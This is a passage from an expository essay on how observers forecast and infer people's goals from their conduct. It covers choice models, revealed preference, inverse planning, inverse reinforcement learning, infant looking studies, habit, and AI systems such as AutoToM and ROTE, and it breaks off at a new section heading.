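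where μ_b plays the part of λ within the nest. The less the unseen parts of the two buses' utilities differ, the larger μ_b is, and the less a traveller gains from having both. If μ is the parameter for the choice between car and bus, then

P(car) = 1 / (1 + 2^(μ/μ_b)).

If the ratio μ/μ_b is 1, the formula gives the car and each bus a probability of one third, as the plain logit rule does. As the ratio approaches zero, the car's probability approaches one half and each bus's approaches one quarter, which is sensible for buses that differ only in colour. Most real cases fall between these two, so the analyst has to estimate the ratio from data. Bierlaire does this with 2,544 observed choices among airline itineraries, putting one-stop flights in a separate nest from non-stop flights. One estimation method gives a ratio of 0.53, and a statistical test clearly rejects the plain logit model.

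The commuter's ferry may need the same treatment. Under the plain rule, it takes the same proportion of passengers from the train and the bus, leaving each with 45 per cent of its former share. But the ferry and the train both avoid road traffic, and a traveller who chose the train for that reason should find the ferry especially attractive. If the observer puts the ferry and the train in one nest with a ratio of 0.5, the ferry gets 61 per cent, the train 23 and the bus 16. The train then loses more than two-thirds of its passengers and the bus two-fifths.

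In a nested model, the observer still has to decide which options belong together, and each option can belong to only one nest. Wise and Hausman (1978), in *A Conditional Probit Model for Qualitative Choice*, called the independence property "quite unrealistic" in many situations. They proposed a model that allows the unseen parts of the utilities to vary together. Such models were hard to compute. McFadden (1976), in *Quantal Choice Analysis*, reported that one exact formula was easy to evaluate for three options, but took a lot of computation for four or five and too much to be practical for more. Researchers later avoided this problem by simulating large numbers of random draws instead of solving the formula.

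### When the observer knows only part of what she wants

So far the observer has known every utility exactly, which no real forecaster does. How much uncertainty about a utility matters depends on how close the options are. Suppose he knows only that the bus is worth between 10 and 14. On the morning the line is closed, his forecast for the bus ranges from 92 to 99 per cent, so he can still be confident. If instead he knows only that the ferry is worth between 15 and 18, his forecast for the ferry ranges from 31 to 66 per cent. He should report that range, because a single figure would overstate what he knows.

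Sometimes a forecaster knows only what someone has chosen before. The economist Paul Samuelson showed in 1938 that past choices can still rule out some later ones. If a shopper buys one basket of goods when she could have afforded another, she reveals that she prefers the first. If her preferences stay the same, she shouldn't later buy the second basket when she could afford the first. In 1967 Sydney Afriat worked out when a list of purchases fits some utility function. Such a function exists unless a chain of these revealed preferences leads back to the basket it started from and includes at least one purchase where she passed over a cheaper basket.

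*The Nonparametric Approach to Demand Analysis* (Varian, 1982) gives a method for forecasting what a shopper will buy without assuming a form for her utility function. Given the new prices and budget, the forecaster considers each basket she could buy and rules out any that would contradict her earlier choices. The forecast is the set of baskets that remain.

Suppose someone spends a weekly allowance on coffee and buns. In the first week, coffees and buns cost $1 each, she has $10, and she buys five of each. In the second week, coffees cost $4 each, buns cost $1 each, she has $21, and she buys three coffees and nine buns. These choices don't conflict, because she couldn't have afforded either week's basket in the other week. In the third week, coffees cost $2 each, buns cost $1 each, and she has $15. How many coffees will she buy?

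Without a record of her purchases, she might buy anywhere from zero to seven coffees. But both earlier baskets now cost $15, so she could buy either again. Suppose she bought six coffees and three buns. She could have afforded that basket in the first week, when it cost $9, but she chose five of each. Choosing it now over five of each would contradict that earlier choice. The same argument rules out seven coffees.

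Suppose she bought two coffees and eleven buns. That would have cost $19 in the second week, when she had $21 and preferred three coffees and nine buns. She can afford three and nine again, so she won't buy two coffees, and by similar reasoning she won't buy one or none. She will therefore buy three, four or five coffees, and nothing in the record favours one of these over the others.

The observer used only past behaviour as data, but he did more than extend a pattern, because she has never bought coffee at $2. He assumed that she chose what she liked best in both weeks and that her tastes have not changed since.

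The range is narrow here because the new price lies between two old ones. If coffee went up to $6 and she had $27, the same two weeks would rule out four coffees, and the forecast would be anything from none to three. Estimates of how people's purchases change with their income can also narrow the range. *Best Nonparametric Bounds on Demand Responses* (2008) combines them with revealed preference to get the tightest bounds on responses to new prices. Real shoppers sometimes contradict themselves, and the paper measures these contradictions by how far tastes would have to shift to explain them.

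### The same end with a different action

In the mornings described above, the commuter's purposes stay fixed and the forecast changes because her options do. A change in her beliefs can alter it just as much. Suppose the line is closed and she hears on the radio that the roads are jammed. She now gives the bus only an even chance of arriving by nine, though she trusts a taxi driver to know the back streets. The expected utility of the bus falls from 14 to 4, just below the taxi's 5. The probability that she takes the taxi rises from about 1 per cent to 59 per cent, with 36 per cent for the bus and 5 per cent for staying at home. She still wants the same things, and the radio report may even be wrong.

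Her beliefs also determine which options she thinks she has. If she hasn't heard about the flood, the observer should use the figures for an ordinary morning, which give a 72.9 per cent chance that she sets out for the station.

The choice rule determines how much probability the observer should assign to actions other than her highest-scoring one. With the line closed and the roads clear, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces the probability that she takes the bus from 98.8 to 60 per cent and raises the probability that she stays at home to 15 per cent. Her wants and beliefs are unchanged, but the observer can no longer be nearly certain that she will go to work.

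Suppose a neighbour has the same job, the same utilities and the same closed line, but no radio. He will probably take the bus while she hails a taxi. Someone who watched them leave could easily conclude that she cares less about money than he does.

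## How are purposes inferred from conduct, and what can conduct not settle?

An onlooker who sees the commuter hail a taxi has to reason backwards, from what she did to what she wants. Psychologists call this inverse planning: the onlooker asks which ends and beliefs would make her actions sensible. He already has a choice rule that turns wants, beliefs and options into probabilities of actions. He can run it in reverse with Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence:

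P(goal | actions, situation) ∝ P(actions | goal, situation) × P(goal | situation).

### Two doors

A woman stands in a hall with one door on her left and another on her right. An observer thinks she is equally likely to want either door. If she wants the left one, he expects her to step left with probability 0.7, step right with probability 0.05, and do something else, such as pause, with probability 0.25. If she wants the right one, he swaps the probabilities of stepping left and right.

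She takes two steps to the left. The probability of those steps is 0.7², or 0.49, if she wants the left door and 0.05², or 0.0025, if she wants the right one. The odds are now 196 to 1 in favour of the left door, or a probability of 99.5 per cent.

Now suppose a screen blocks the left side of the hall, so she can reach the left door only by going right and around the end of the screen. She takes two steps to the right. In the open hall, these steps would have been evidence against the left door by 196 to 1. With the screen there, someone who wants the left door also steps right with probability 0.7, so the steps are equally likely under both goals and the odds stay at 1 to 1. Once she rounds the screen and heads left, each step multiplies the odds for the left door by 14.

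The same arithmetic shows why varied action can be such good evidence of a purpose. Perhaps the woman doesn't care about the door and just tends to turn left. Two steps to the left fit that habit as well as they fit wanting the door, and so would forty. If she later comes in at the far end of the hall, the door is on her right. She then steps right with probability 0.7 if she wants the door, but only 0.05 if she just tends to turn left. Two steps to the right therefore favour the view that she wants the door by 196 to 1.

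To forecast her next step, he averages over the goals she might have:

P(next action | past actions) = Σ P(next action | goal) × P(goal | past actions).

If someone puts the screen up after her first two steps to the left, he will expect her to go right, though she has never done so. In *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe used a model of this kind to predict how an agent will act in new situations or under new constraints.

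### Do people reason this way?

*Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compared such a model with people's judgements. Sixteen participants watched a dot move through a simple maze that showed three possible goals, A, B and C. The experimenters told them that the dot was an intelligent alien heading for a goal. The animation stopped partway, and participants rated how likely each goal was.

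In some mazes, a solid wall stood in the dot's way. In others, the wall had a gap that offered a short cut to B. When the dot went round a solid wall, participants thought A and B were about equally likely to be its goal. When it went round a wall with a gap, they thought B was much less likely, because a dot heading for B would have gone through the gap.

The model calculated the most efficient route to each goal and assumed that the dot usually, but not always, took the best step. The version that fitted best also let the dot change its goal now and then. Its probabilities correlated at 0.97 with participants' average ratings, against 0.82 for a version with one fixed goal. However, a crude rule based only on the dot's latest movement reached 0.96, because it gave much the same answers as the planning model in most of the mazes. They differed when the latest steps fitted goals A and B equally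 well but the dot had earlier gone round a wall instead of through a gap in it. Participants then rated A nearly twice as likely as B, as the planning model did, while the crude rule rated them nearly equal.

These figures measure agreement between the model and the participants, not how often either was right. The participants had an easier task than most observers, because they knew from the start that the dot had a goal and which goals were possible.

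### Inverse reinforcement learning

Computer scientists study a closely related problem called inverse reinforcement learning. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as it can. The reward, which corresponds to utility, is a number that the designer attaches to each state or action. The program ends up with a policy, a rule that assigns an action to every state. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000), Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell instead started from a policy, assumed that it was the best one for some reward, and looked for that reward.

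They chose not to simply copy the policy because, as The Gradient's *Learning from humans* reports, they held that the reward defines a task in a form that transfers better to new settings. For example, the commuter's utilities still gave a forecast when the line closed.

This works only if the observer recovers the right reward, and Ng and Russell called degeneracy the key issue: many different rewards make the same policy optimal. If the commuter always takes her best option, her forty journeys imply only that

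*u*(train) ≥ *u*(bus), *u*(train) ≥ *u*(taxi) and *u*(train) ≥ *u*(home).

Utilities of 16, 14, 5 and 0 satisfy these conditions. So do 16, 0, 5 and 14, and with those she would stay at home when the line closes. Four zeros satisfy them too, because all options are equally good if she doesn't care about anything.

Ng and Russell suggested choosing the reward that favors the observed policy over the alternatives by the widest margin. If the commuter's utilities must lie between 0 and 1, this rule assigns 1 to the train and 0 to everything else. This single answer does not help the observer predict what she will do when there is no train. The method has more evidence to use when the record covers many different states.

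A program can also perform well without finding the right reward. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) described an algorithm that performs nearly as well as an expert, judged by the expert's own reward, even though it may never recover that reward. Success at the demonstrated task is therefore weak evidence that the program could predict what the expert would do elsewhere.

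### The diner who walks past

Beliefs make the problem harder. A diner walks past a Thai restaurant and eats somewhere else. She may dislike Thai food, or she may like it and think the restaurant is closed. The difference matters for predicting what she will do when she learns the restaurant is open.

Suppose 80 per cent of people in town like the restaurant, and one person in ten thinks it is closed. Someone who dislikes it, or thinks it is closed, walks past with probability 0.95. Someone who likes it and thinks it is open walks past with probability 0.05. If a diner walks past, Bayes' rule gives a 63 per cent chance that she dislikes the restaurant, 25 per cent that she likes it but thinks it is closed, and 12 per cent that she likes it and thinks it is open.

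Now suppose it is a Monday, when many restaurants close, and six people in ten think this one is closed. The chance that she dislikes it falls to 29 per cent, and the chance that she likes it but thinks it is closed rises to 69 per cent. She did the same thing on both evenings, but the observer changed his mind about her tastes because he assumed something different about her beliefs.

What people want is much easier to infer when we know what they know. Ying, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind*, studied this in a treasure-hunt game with 222 participants. Some of the treasure chests stood behind barriers, and only one wizard held the amulet that would open a given barrier. Participants could search for themselves or take a small penalty to watch another player, who they knew had been told where the amulet was. On one map they watched for an average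 of 2.9 steps. With two more wizards on the map, they watched for 7.0 steps, because it took longer to tell from the other player's path which wizard that player was heading for. The researchers' model inferred the other player's goal and weighed the penalty for watching against the penalty for searching. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.83 with how long people watched.

### Wants and mistakes

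An observer may also mistake an error for a preference. In Stich's example, a boy at a lemonade stand gives two cents too little in change. This fits both a boy who wants to give the right change but can't add and a boy who can add but wants to keep the two cents.

The logit rule allows for random errors, but some people make the same mistake repeatedly. Suppose a man sincerely wants to stop smoking but lights a cigarette after lunch twenty days in a row. An observer who treats each cigarette as an independent slip with a probability of 0.1 will give the run a probability of 10⁻²⁰ and conclude that the man doesn't want to stop. The observer will probably predict the cigarette on the twenty-first day correctly, but may be surprised when the man pays for a course to help him quit.

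In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann argue that observation alone can never separate wants from mistakes. They describe an agent by a reward *R* and a planner *p*, which turns a reward into a policy and includes all the agent's skills, biases and errors. An observer who knows the agent's policy π looks for pairs of planner and reward with *p*(*R*) = π. Every possible reward belongs to such a pair, because one possible planner produces π whatever the reward is.

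When too many explanations fit the evidence, the usual advice to prefer the simplest does not always rule out absurd ones. Armstrong and Mindermann treated each explanation as a pair, consisting of what the agent wants and how it acts on those wants. They measured a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. By this measure, some absurd pairs are about as simple as any pair that fits the agent's policy, π. In one, the agent wants nothing and follows π regardless. In another, the agent's only want at each moment is to do whatever π prescribes. Any pair that fits must contain enough information to produce π, and a program that produces π needs only a few more lines to describe either of these pairs.

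A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to record how strongly each bias affects them. Anchoring, for example, is a bias in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for something. An account of anchoring would have to explain why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Even a sensible account of someone's conduct has an alternative of nearly the same length that reverses both the reward and the planner, and so fits the same conduct. For example, the reversed account of a commuter who gets to work by nine is that she hates being there by then and always picks the option she likes least.

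A short proof shows that the twin exists if the programming language can express a reversal in little code. The claim that sensible accounts are longer than absurd ones is less secure. Armstrong and Mindermann present it as a conjecture, supported partly by evidence that people in different cultures disagree about what is rational, and that even one person's view of it changes over time.

Armstrong and Mindermann's result is a more serious problem for helping the commuter than for forecasting what she will do. A machine that adopted the twin account and tried to help her would keep her away from work. But they assume that the observer knows the agent's whole policy and can already predict everything she does. A real forecaster has seen only part of the policy, so he needs to know which accounts lead to different forecasts for situations he hasn't seen.

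### Ambiguities that change the forecast

Each account in the table below fits the commuter's forty train journeys. The forecasts assume, as before, that every ten minutes or four dollars spent on travel lowers her utility by one unit. They also assume that she knows about the disruption and, except where the account differs, takes her best option.

| Account of the forty journeys | Line closed | Train an hour late |
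|---|---|---|
| She wants to be at work by nine | Bus | Bus |
| The same, with every utility doubled | Bus | Bus |
| She wants the opposite and picks her worst option | Bus | Bus |
| She wants to ride the train | Stays at home | Train |
| She repeats what she did before | No forecast | Train |

An observer doesn't need to choose between the top three accounts, because they lead to the same forecast in every situation. But he must apply the reversal consistently. If he combined the reversed wants with an ordinary choice rule, he would expect her to stay at home.

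Wanting to be at work by nine and wanting to ride the train lead to the same predictions about a commuter only while the train gets her there on time. In reinforcement learning terms, the two rewards agree under the old dynamics, meaning what each action used to lead to. An observer can easily confuse them if he assigns a utility to each action instead of each outcome. If he assigns 16 to taking the train, that number depends on the train arriving before nine, and it becomes wrong when the train starts arriving later.

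Some rewards differ by more than scale and still never lead to different choices. Lecture slides from the University of Edinburgh describe a chess program that receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. If its designer adds 0.1 for capturing a pawn and 0.5 for capturing a queen, the program may start to chase pieces at the expense of winning. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell found a safe way to add extra rewards. The designer gives each position *s* a number Φ(*s*), and adds Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*) to the reward for moving from *s* to *s*′. Over a whole game, these additions sum to the last Φ minus the first. If every finished position has a Φ of 0, the sum is −Φ(start) however the program plays, so the additions can't change which way of playing is best. An observer who can't tell which of the two rewards the program has will therefore forecast the same best move under either one.

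### Narrowing the possibilities

If two accounts of an agent's purpose lead to different forecasts in some situation, an observer can test them by watching the agent there. This is why the observer had to see Heider's particle start from a new point, and why he has to watch the lemonade seller serve more customers. If the seller is bad at sums, he should give too much change about as often as too little, and the chance that ten mistakes in a row would all favour him is 1 in 1,024. Sometimes the observer can create the situation, for example by telling the diner that the restaurant is open and seeing whether she turns back.

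Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing an agent in enough different environments can resolve this kind of ambiguity if the agent always chooses the best option. They deny that this will always work if the agent makes mistakes. A sufficiently cunning thief might hand out a few extra cents to look honest.

An observer can also ask the diner for her reason. Suppose she says she thought the restaurant was closed. If that is true, she would say it with probability 0.8. If she dislikes the food, she might still say it to a stranger with probability 0.1, so the remark multiplies the odds that she was mistaken, rather than put off by the food, by eight. But if the owner asks, a diner who dislikes the food might say it out of politeness with probability 0.6, and the remark then multiplies the odds by only 1.3. Her remark is an action with a purpose, so the observer has to consider what she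 wanted to achieve by making it.

An observer also relies on what he assumes about people before he watches or asks. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people routinely judge one another's wants and mistakes, and often agree. If conduct and simplicity can't settle what someone wants, people must share further assumptions about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions.

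Such assumptions make an observer slower to understand unusual people, such as Stich's spider collector, Brown. Suppose an observer begins at 1,000 to 1 against anyone travelling to the desert for a spider, and each thing he sees Brown do is 14 times as likely if Brown is after a spider as if he is not. After two observations, the odds are still about 5 to 1 against. After three, they are nearly 3 to 1 in favour. If the observer had started by giving that purpose a probability of zero, no amount of evidence would have changed his mind.

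### Automated systems

Inverse planning used to require a researcher to list the possible goals and beliefs by hand. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) uses a large language model to do this instead. The program takes a story and a question about someone's state of mind. The language model proposes which mental variables matter, suggests a few values for each and estimates the probabilities that connect them. The program then applies Bayes' rule. If the answer is too uncertain, it adds another variable or includes earlier parts of the story.

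In one story, a florist called Kavya sees fresh roses in her shop. A monkey damages them without her knowledge, and she starts to arrange them in a bouquet. The program's initial model covered only the state of the roses, what Kavya observed and what she believed, and it gave a probability of 0.50 that she believed the roses were fresh. The program then added her goal and her action. Someone who wants a beautiful bouquet would be unlikely to start arranging roses she thought were damaged, so the action is evidence that Kavya believes they are fresh.

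The program answered 80.9 per cent of questions correctly across five sets of test questions, while GPT-4o, the language model it used, answered 63.4 per cent correctly on its own. The difference was largest on a set with very long descriptions (75.5 against 44.0 per cent) and smallest on a set of open-ended stories (86.9 against 82.4 per cent). GPT-4o dates from 2024, and language models have improved a great deal since, so these scores don't show how much the method would add to a current one. The question writers also fixed the answers, which removes much of the ambiguity that an observer of real people faces. Zhang and colleagues report that the program sometimes generates irrelevant hypotheses or omits a mental variable that matters.

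Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) studied movement instead of stories in *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*. They simulated walkers who chose among 24 destinations, such as places to eat or attend class. All the destinations were open, but many walkers wrongly believed that a few were closed. A neural network predicted a walker's destination from some of the walker's earlier trips and part of the current one.

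Guessing the walker's destination at random would be right about 4 per cent of the time, and choosing the walker's most frequent destination was right 12.3 per cent of the time. After half the walk, the network was right 36.3 per cent of the time and a Bayesian inverse planner 34.8 per cent. After the whole walk, the network was right 55.6 per cent of the time and the planner 93.1 per cent. The planner had a large advantage because its choice rule closely matched the near-shortest routes that the simulated walkers took, but it was still wrong about two times in three after half the walk. No one has such a well-matched rule for real pedestrians.

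The network recovered wants better than beliefs. It scored 33.3 per cent at identifying the destinations that a walker wrongly thought were closed, on a measure that penalises both false alarms and misses. Without the part that estimated beliefs, its accuracy on destinations changed by less than one percentage point.

Doering and colleagues also tested whether the network could predict what a walker would do with different wants or beliefs. Halfway through a walk, they edited the network's estimate of one or the other, made the same change to the simulated walker and compared the predicted destination with the walker's actual one. The network's top prediction was correct in only 6 to 22 per cent of cases, depending on the test, but the actual destination was among its top five predictions in 33 to 47 per cent.

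The network learnt from examples labelled with each walker's true wants and beliefs, but records of real journeys do not include these labels. Doering and colleagues suggest using the places people visit as a rough guide to what they want. To infer beliefs, they suggest looking for people who change their route only after an operator announces a disruption.

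## Do people predict one another by ends or by habits?

An observer who can infer what someone wants could use that to predict what they will do, or could simply expect them to do what they did last time, which takes less effort. To find out which method people use, psychologists have created situations in which the two lead to different predictions. Many of these experiments tested infants, who have had little time to learn what people usually do.

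### Infants who see how an action ends

Infants tend to look longer at events that surprise them. In 1998 the psychologist Amanda Woodward used this to test what six-month-olds expect. As Daum, Attig and colleagues describe in *Actions Seen through Babies' Eyes* (2012), the infants watched a hand reach for one of two objects until they lost interest, and then the objects changed places. The hand then either repeated its old movement, which now took it to the other object, or moved in a new direction to reach the same object as before. The infants looked longer when the hand went for the other object, although the movement was familiar.

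In Gergely, Nádasdy, Csibra and Bíró (1995), twelve-month-olds watched a small circle jump over a barrier to reach a larger circle. Once the barrier was gone, they looked longer if the small circle still jumped than if it went straight to the larger one, which it had never done before. Infants who simply expected the small circle to repeat its earlier movement should have found the straight path more surprising. A second group had first seen the circle jump with no barrier in its way, and these infants did not look longer at the later jump.

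Liu and Spelke (2016) found a similar expectation in younger infants. In three experiments with 60 six-month-olds, the infants expected an agent to take the most efficient path that its surroundings allowed, and they responded to an unfamiliar curved path according to how efficient it was.

Some psychologists think infants learn to see goals in other people's actions by pursuing goals of their own, because early experiments suggested that infants who can't yet reach for things see no goal in other people's reaches. Woo (2023), in *Infants rationally infer the goals of other people's reaches*, used five experiments with 117 infants to test whether young infants instead assume that a reach has some goal, without assuming which one.

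Skerry and Spelke (2014) describe an interpretation of findings like Woodward's and Gergely's in which infants combine outcomes, paths and obstacles to identify an agent's goal and anticipate what it will do next. But both experiments measured how long infants looked once the action was over. Teglas and Bonatti (2016), in *Infants anticipate probabilistic but not deterministic outcomes*, point out that infants may be surprised without having anticipated anything.

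### Where infants look beforehand

To test prediction more directly, researchers use eye trackers to see whether infants look at the end point of an action before the agent gets there. Ambrosini, Reddy and colleagues (2013) found in *Looking Ahead* that infants did this at six months when an adult reached with the whole hand, and from eight months also when the adult used a precision grip. However, an infant who looks ahead of a moving hand may only be extending the hand's path.

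Cannon and Woodward (2012) tried to find out whether infants predict a reach from its goal or its path. Eleven-month-olds saw a hand grasp the same one of two objects three times. The objects then changed places, and the hand set out again but stopped before its direction was clear. The infants looked towards the object it had grasped before, now in its new place, as expected if they were predicting from the goal.

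*Infants' perception of goal-directed actions* (Ganglmayer, Attig and colleagues, 2019) did not reproduce this result. The first study consisted of five experiments with 144 twelve-month-olds. The first experiment used a cartoon fish, and later ones were steadily more like Cannon and Woodward's, ending with a close copy that used new videos because the originals were unavailable. A second study, in another laboratory, tested 104 people: 11-month-olds, 32-month-olds and adults. Infants did not predict from the goal in any experiment. They looked along the old path, whether the agent was a human hand or a cartoon.

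Markus Paulus and colleagues (2011) had already tested what happens when a shorter route opens. Nine-month-olds and adults watched an agent repeatedly walk to a goal by the longer of two paths because the shorter one was impassable. The experimenters then made both paths passable. On the first trial, both groups looked towards the longer path. After seeing the agent take the shorter one, the adults changed their prediction, but the infants kept looking towards the longer path. These infants seemed to expect the agent to ignore the newly opened direct route, whereas those in Gergely's experiment had seemed to expect an agent to take it.

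### Why the two measures disagree

The disagreement also appears when the same infants are measured both ways. Daum and colleagues took both measurements from 24 nine-month-olds. A cartoon fish swam behind a round screen and came out beside either a toy duck or a toy turtle. After eight trials with the same goal, the toys changed places. Nineteen infants then looked longer after the fish went to the other toy, a sign of surprise. But before the fish came out, only six looked towards the old toy in its new place, while nine looked towards the old place and nine did not look ahead at all.

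All six infants who predicted from the goal also looked longer when the goal changed. This might mean that anticipating a goal is a harder version of the same skill, but the evidence is weak. Even if the two measures were unrelated, there would be about a one in five chance that all six were among the 19 infants who looked longer.

A second experiment used only the eye movements, with 24 people in each of five age groups.

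| Age | Looked to the old goal's new place | Looked to the old place |
|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 25% | 48% |
| 12 months | 27% | 42% |
| 24 months | 42% | 40% |
| 36 months | 58% | 27% |
| Adults | 59% | 15% |

Viewers looked mostly at the goal's new location only from about the age of three, and even the adults looked there in fewer than two-thirds of cases.

One reason for the mismatch is that an infant who looks ahead has less information, and only a second or so to use it, while an infant who has seen the whole action can compare its result with what came before. Daum and colleagues also speculate that looking time mainly reflects the visual pathway that identifies objects, while anticipatory gaze mainly reflects the one that locates them. That would explain why the infants could know which toy the fish was after and still look in the wrong place.

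Another possibility is that anticipatory gaze is a poor measure. Kampis, Kármán and colleagues (2021), in *A two-lab direct replication attempt of Southgate, Senju and Csibra (2007)*, tested 160 two-year-olds with the original experiment's videos. Even when the children did not have to account for a false belief, only about half looked to where the person in the video was about to act. If a test can't detect prediction in an easy case, its failure to detect prediction from goals is weak evidence that infants can't make such predictions.

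At later ages, too, people's gaze can differ from their spoken predictions. In another experiment, a cartoon turtle said it wanted lettuce as fast as possible, then walked behind a screen that hid a fork between a short path and a long one. On the first trial, none of the groups tested (five-year-olds, fifteen-year-olds and adults) looked towards the short path more often than chance. Yet when asked what the turtle would do, five-year-olds predicted that it would act efficiently. The infant studies therefore show that infants notice when an agent changes its goal, but there is no secure evidence that infants use goals to predict where an agent will go when the usual path leads elsewhere.

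### Adults and the new shortcut

A habit is an action triggered by a familiar cue, whether or not the person still wants its result. Someone whose office moves from the third floor to the fifth may keep pressing the lift button for the third. *Plans, Habits, and Theory of Mind* (Gershman, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2016) asked whether adults allow for habits when they predict what others will do.

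In the first experiment, 264 adults saw a map and predicted which route someone would take between home and work. Some saw the person take the shortest route twice, and others saw it eight times. Then a new shortcut opened. After two repetitions, 94 per cent predicted that the person would use it, and after eight, 86 per cent did. The participants could have believed that repetition creates habits, or that someone who keeps choosing a route must like it.

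The participants probably expected too much planning. Gershman and colleagues cite research in which most people who had been through a virtual maze nine times overlooked half of the shortcuts that opened later. When the experimenters revealed that the person on the map had ignored the shortcut, many participants who had not predicted this explained it as habit. Words such as "routine" or "autopilot" appeared in 43 per cent of explanations after two repetitions and 57 per cent after eight.

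Two further experiments described a commuter called Bob. When the question mentioned habit, 51 participants put the chance that Bob would stick to his usual route at about 30 per cent after five days. Their estimates rose with more repetitions and levelled off near 50 per cent. When the question didn't mention habit, 33 other participants gave estimates that hardly rose.

People relied on habit much more when the action was small. In another story, a man starts a new job and learns that his office door will jam if he turns the knob anticlockwise. Participants predicted which way he would turn it, on a scale from 0 (definitely anticlockwise) to 100 (definitely clockwise). The average answer was 83 when his doorknobs at home turned clockwise and 41 when they turned anticlockwise, so in the second case participants thought he was slightly more likely to jam the door than to open it.

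Participants also expected him to follow his habit when he rushed and his purpose when he stopped to think. When his knobs at home turned anticlockwise, the average was 33 if he was late for a meeting and turned the knob at once, but 64 if he arrived early and hesitated first. Gershman and colleagues suggest that people may associate habit with short everyday movements and planning with journeys. The story may also have prompted participants to consider habit, because there is little reason to mention someone's doorknobs at home unless they matter.

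People overlook habits in their own behaviour too. Asaf Mazar and Wendy Wood (2022) compared students' explanations of their coffee drinking with records of when they drank it. The students attributed their drinking more to tiredness than to habit, but habit predicted it at least as well as tiredness did. The study tested explanations, but the same mistake could easily lead to wrong predictions. Someone who thinks his friend drinks coffee because she is tired will expect her to skip it after a good night's sleep, and he will be wrong if she drinks it whenever she sits down at her desk.

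Even so, observers seem to find simulated people more believable when they have habits. In *Generative Embodied Multiple Behavior Control Systems for Human-Like Agents*, Bao, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave simulated people habits as well as goals, drawing on a collection of 571 everyday habits. They report that this made the simulated people seem more human-like in evaluations that included studies with 94 participants.

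### Scripts written as programs

If much of everyday conduct is routine, people may predict it better by looking for the routine than for the purpose behind it. *Modeling Others' Minds as Code* (Jha, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents ROTE, a system built on this idea. In the paper's example, a driver who doesn't know where a pedestrian is going or what she believes can still expect her to wait for the green light and then cross.

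ROTE takes a short record of an agent's actions and uses a language model to write many small programs to reproduce them. It then uses Bayes' rule to estimate how probable each program is. Each program picks one action in each situation. To allow for error, ROTE gives that action a probability of 1 − ε and divides ε equally among the others. If ε is 0.1 and there are six possible actions, the other five each have a probability of 0.02. Each action that one program predicts correctly and another gets wrong then multiplies the odds in favour of the first by 45. ROTE forecasts the next action by running the most probable programs and averaging their predictions, weighted by the programs' probabilities.

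An inverse planner assumes that the agent plans in a certain way, then searches for the agent's goal. ROTE searches for the whole procedure the agent uses to choose its actions, which need not involve a goal.

The main tests took place in a grid with walls and coloured blocks. Jha and colleagues wrote ten programs to control the agents. One walked left until it hit a wall, then right until it hit another. A second snaked up and down the grid, and a third searched for the shortest path to a green block and carried the block towards a corner. ROTE had no access to these programs. The researchers compared it with the inverse planner AutoToM, a neural network trained to imitate the agents, and a language model asked directly for the next action.

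ROTE beat all three. The table gives the best results the researchers list for predicting several actions ahead. It omits the imitation network, which has no figure in that list. The human agents are discussed below.

| Method | Scripted agents | Human agents |
|---|---|---|
| ROTE | 52% | 33% |
| Language model asked directly | 34% | 18% |
| AutoToM | 20% | 16% |
| Random guess among six actions | 17% | 17% |

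This is poor evidence against inverse planning in general, because AutoToM did about as well as guessing. AutoToM scored zero with two of the three language models that Jha and colleagues tried, so it probably produced no usable predictions with those two. All three models were small, and AutoToM had done far better on stories when it used the larger GPT-4o.

The researchers asked ten people to act out the ten scripts in their own way, for 30 steps each. Another 25 people watched the first 20 steps of a run and predicted the next five. ROTE predicted the ten people's actions about as accurately as the 25 observers did, even though the observers had also seen three other runs by the same agent and ROTE had not. For the scripted agents, the difference in accuracy between ROTE and the observers was not statistically significant, but with so few observers the study could have missed a modest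 difference.

ROTE was better than people at predicting some repetitive tasks, such as moving up if possible and otherwise down, or walking in an L shape. People were better at predicting tasks with a goal, such as moving all the pink blocks to a corner. But they were also better at predicting a clockwise patrol of the grid, which is a routine. Jha and colleagues accept that the contrast between routines and goals doesn't explain all the differences.

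Most of the agents in the grid were scripted, and even the humans followed scripts from the researchers, so the experiment could not show how much of ordinary behavior is routine. In a second test, language models did chores in a simulated home, and the task was to predict which of 19 kinds of action they would take next. ROTE again did best, but its accuracy fell when the researchers forced its programs to follow a fixed list of modes, such as patrolling or fetching. The researchers suggest that inverse planning may suit this kind of setting better.

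### Moving a script to a new place

ROTE's programs also worked in places where ROTE had not seen the agent act. Jha and colleagues showed ROTE 20 steps of a scripted agent's behavior, moved the agent to a grid with a different layout, and had ROTE predict the next ten actions using the programs it had already written, with the same probabilities. ROTE was less accurate than in the original grid, but more accurate than the other methods.

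This worked because a script can refer to the situation. An agent that walks left until it hits a wall may take six steps in one room and nine in another. An observer who recorded only "six steps left" would be wrong in the second room. So an observer who knows the script can sometimes predict actions that vary with the situation without knowing their purpose.

Some programs include a goal, though. Three of the ten scripted agents searched for the shortest path to something, as the agent with the green block did. If someone puts up a wall, that agent goes round it, and a program that predicts this has to include the agent's destination. ROTE can write such programs, so its success doesn't show that a forecaster can do without ends.

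ROTE can also predict many steps ahead quickly once it has written its programs, although writing them takes time. AutoToM and the language model had to work out a new answer for every step. People crossing a busy street may likewise rely on scripts because they are quick to apply.

Acting on a prediction of someone's routine may disrupt that routine. Patel and Chernova (2026), in *Robots That Take Initiative*, tested two systems that learn household routines so that a robot can fetch or put away objects before anyone asks. Both scored above 0.6 out of 1 on recorded behaviour, using a measure that penalises false alarms and misses. Their scores fell to 0.22 and 0.002 in a simulation where a language model played a resident who reacted to the robot. A method that grouped actions under goals, such as making breakfast, scored 0.39. Some of its advantage may have come from also learning which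 of the robot's actions residents tended to undo.

### The dispute over beliefs and desires

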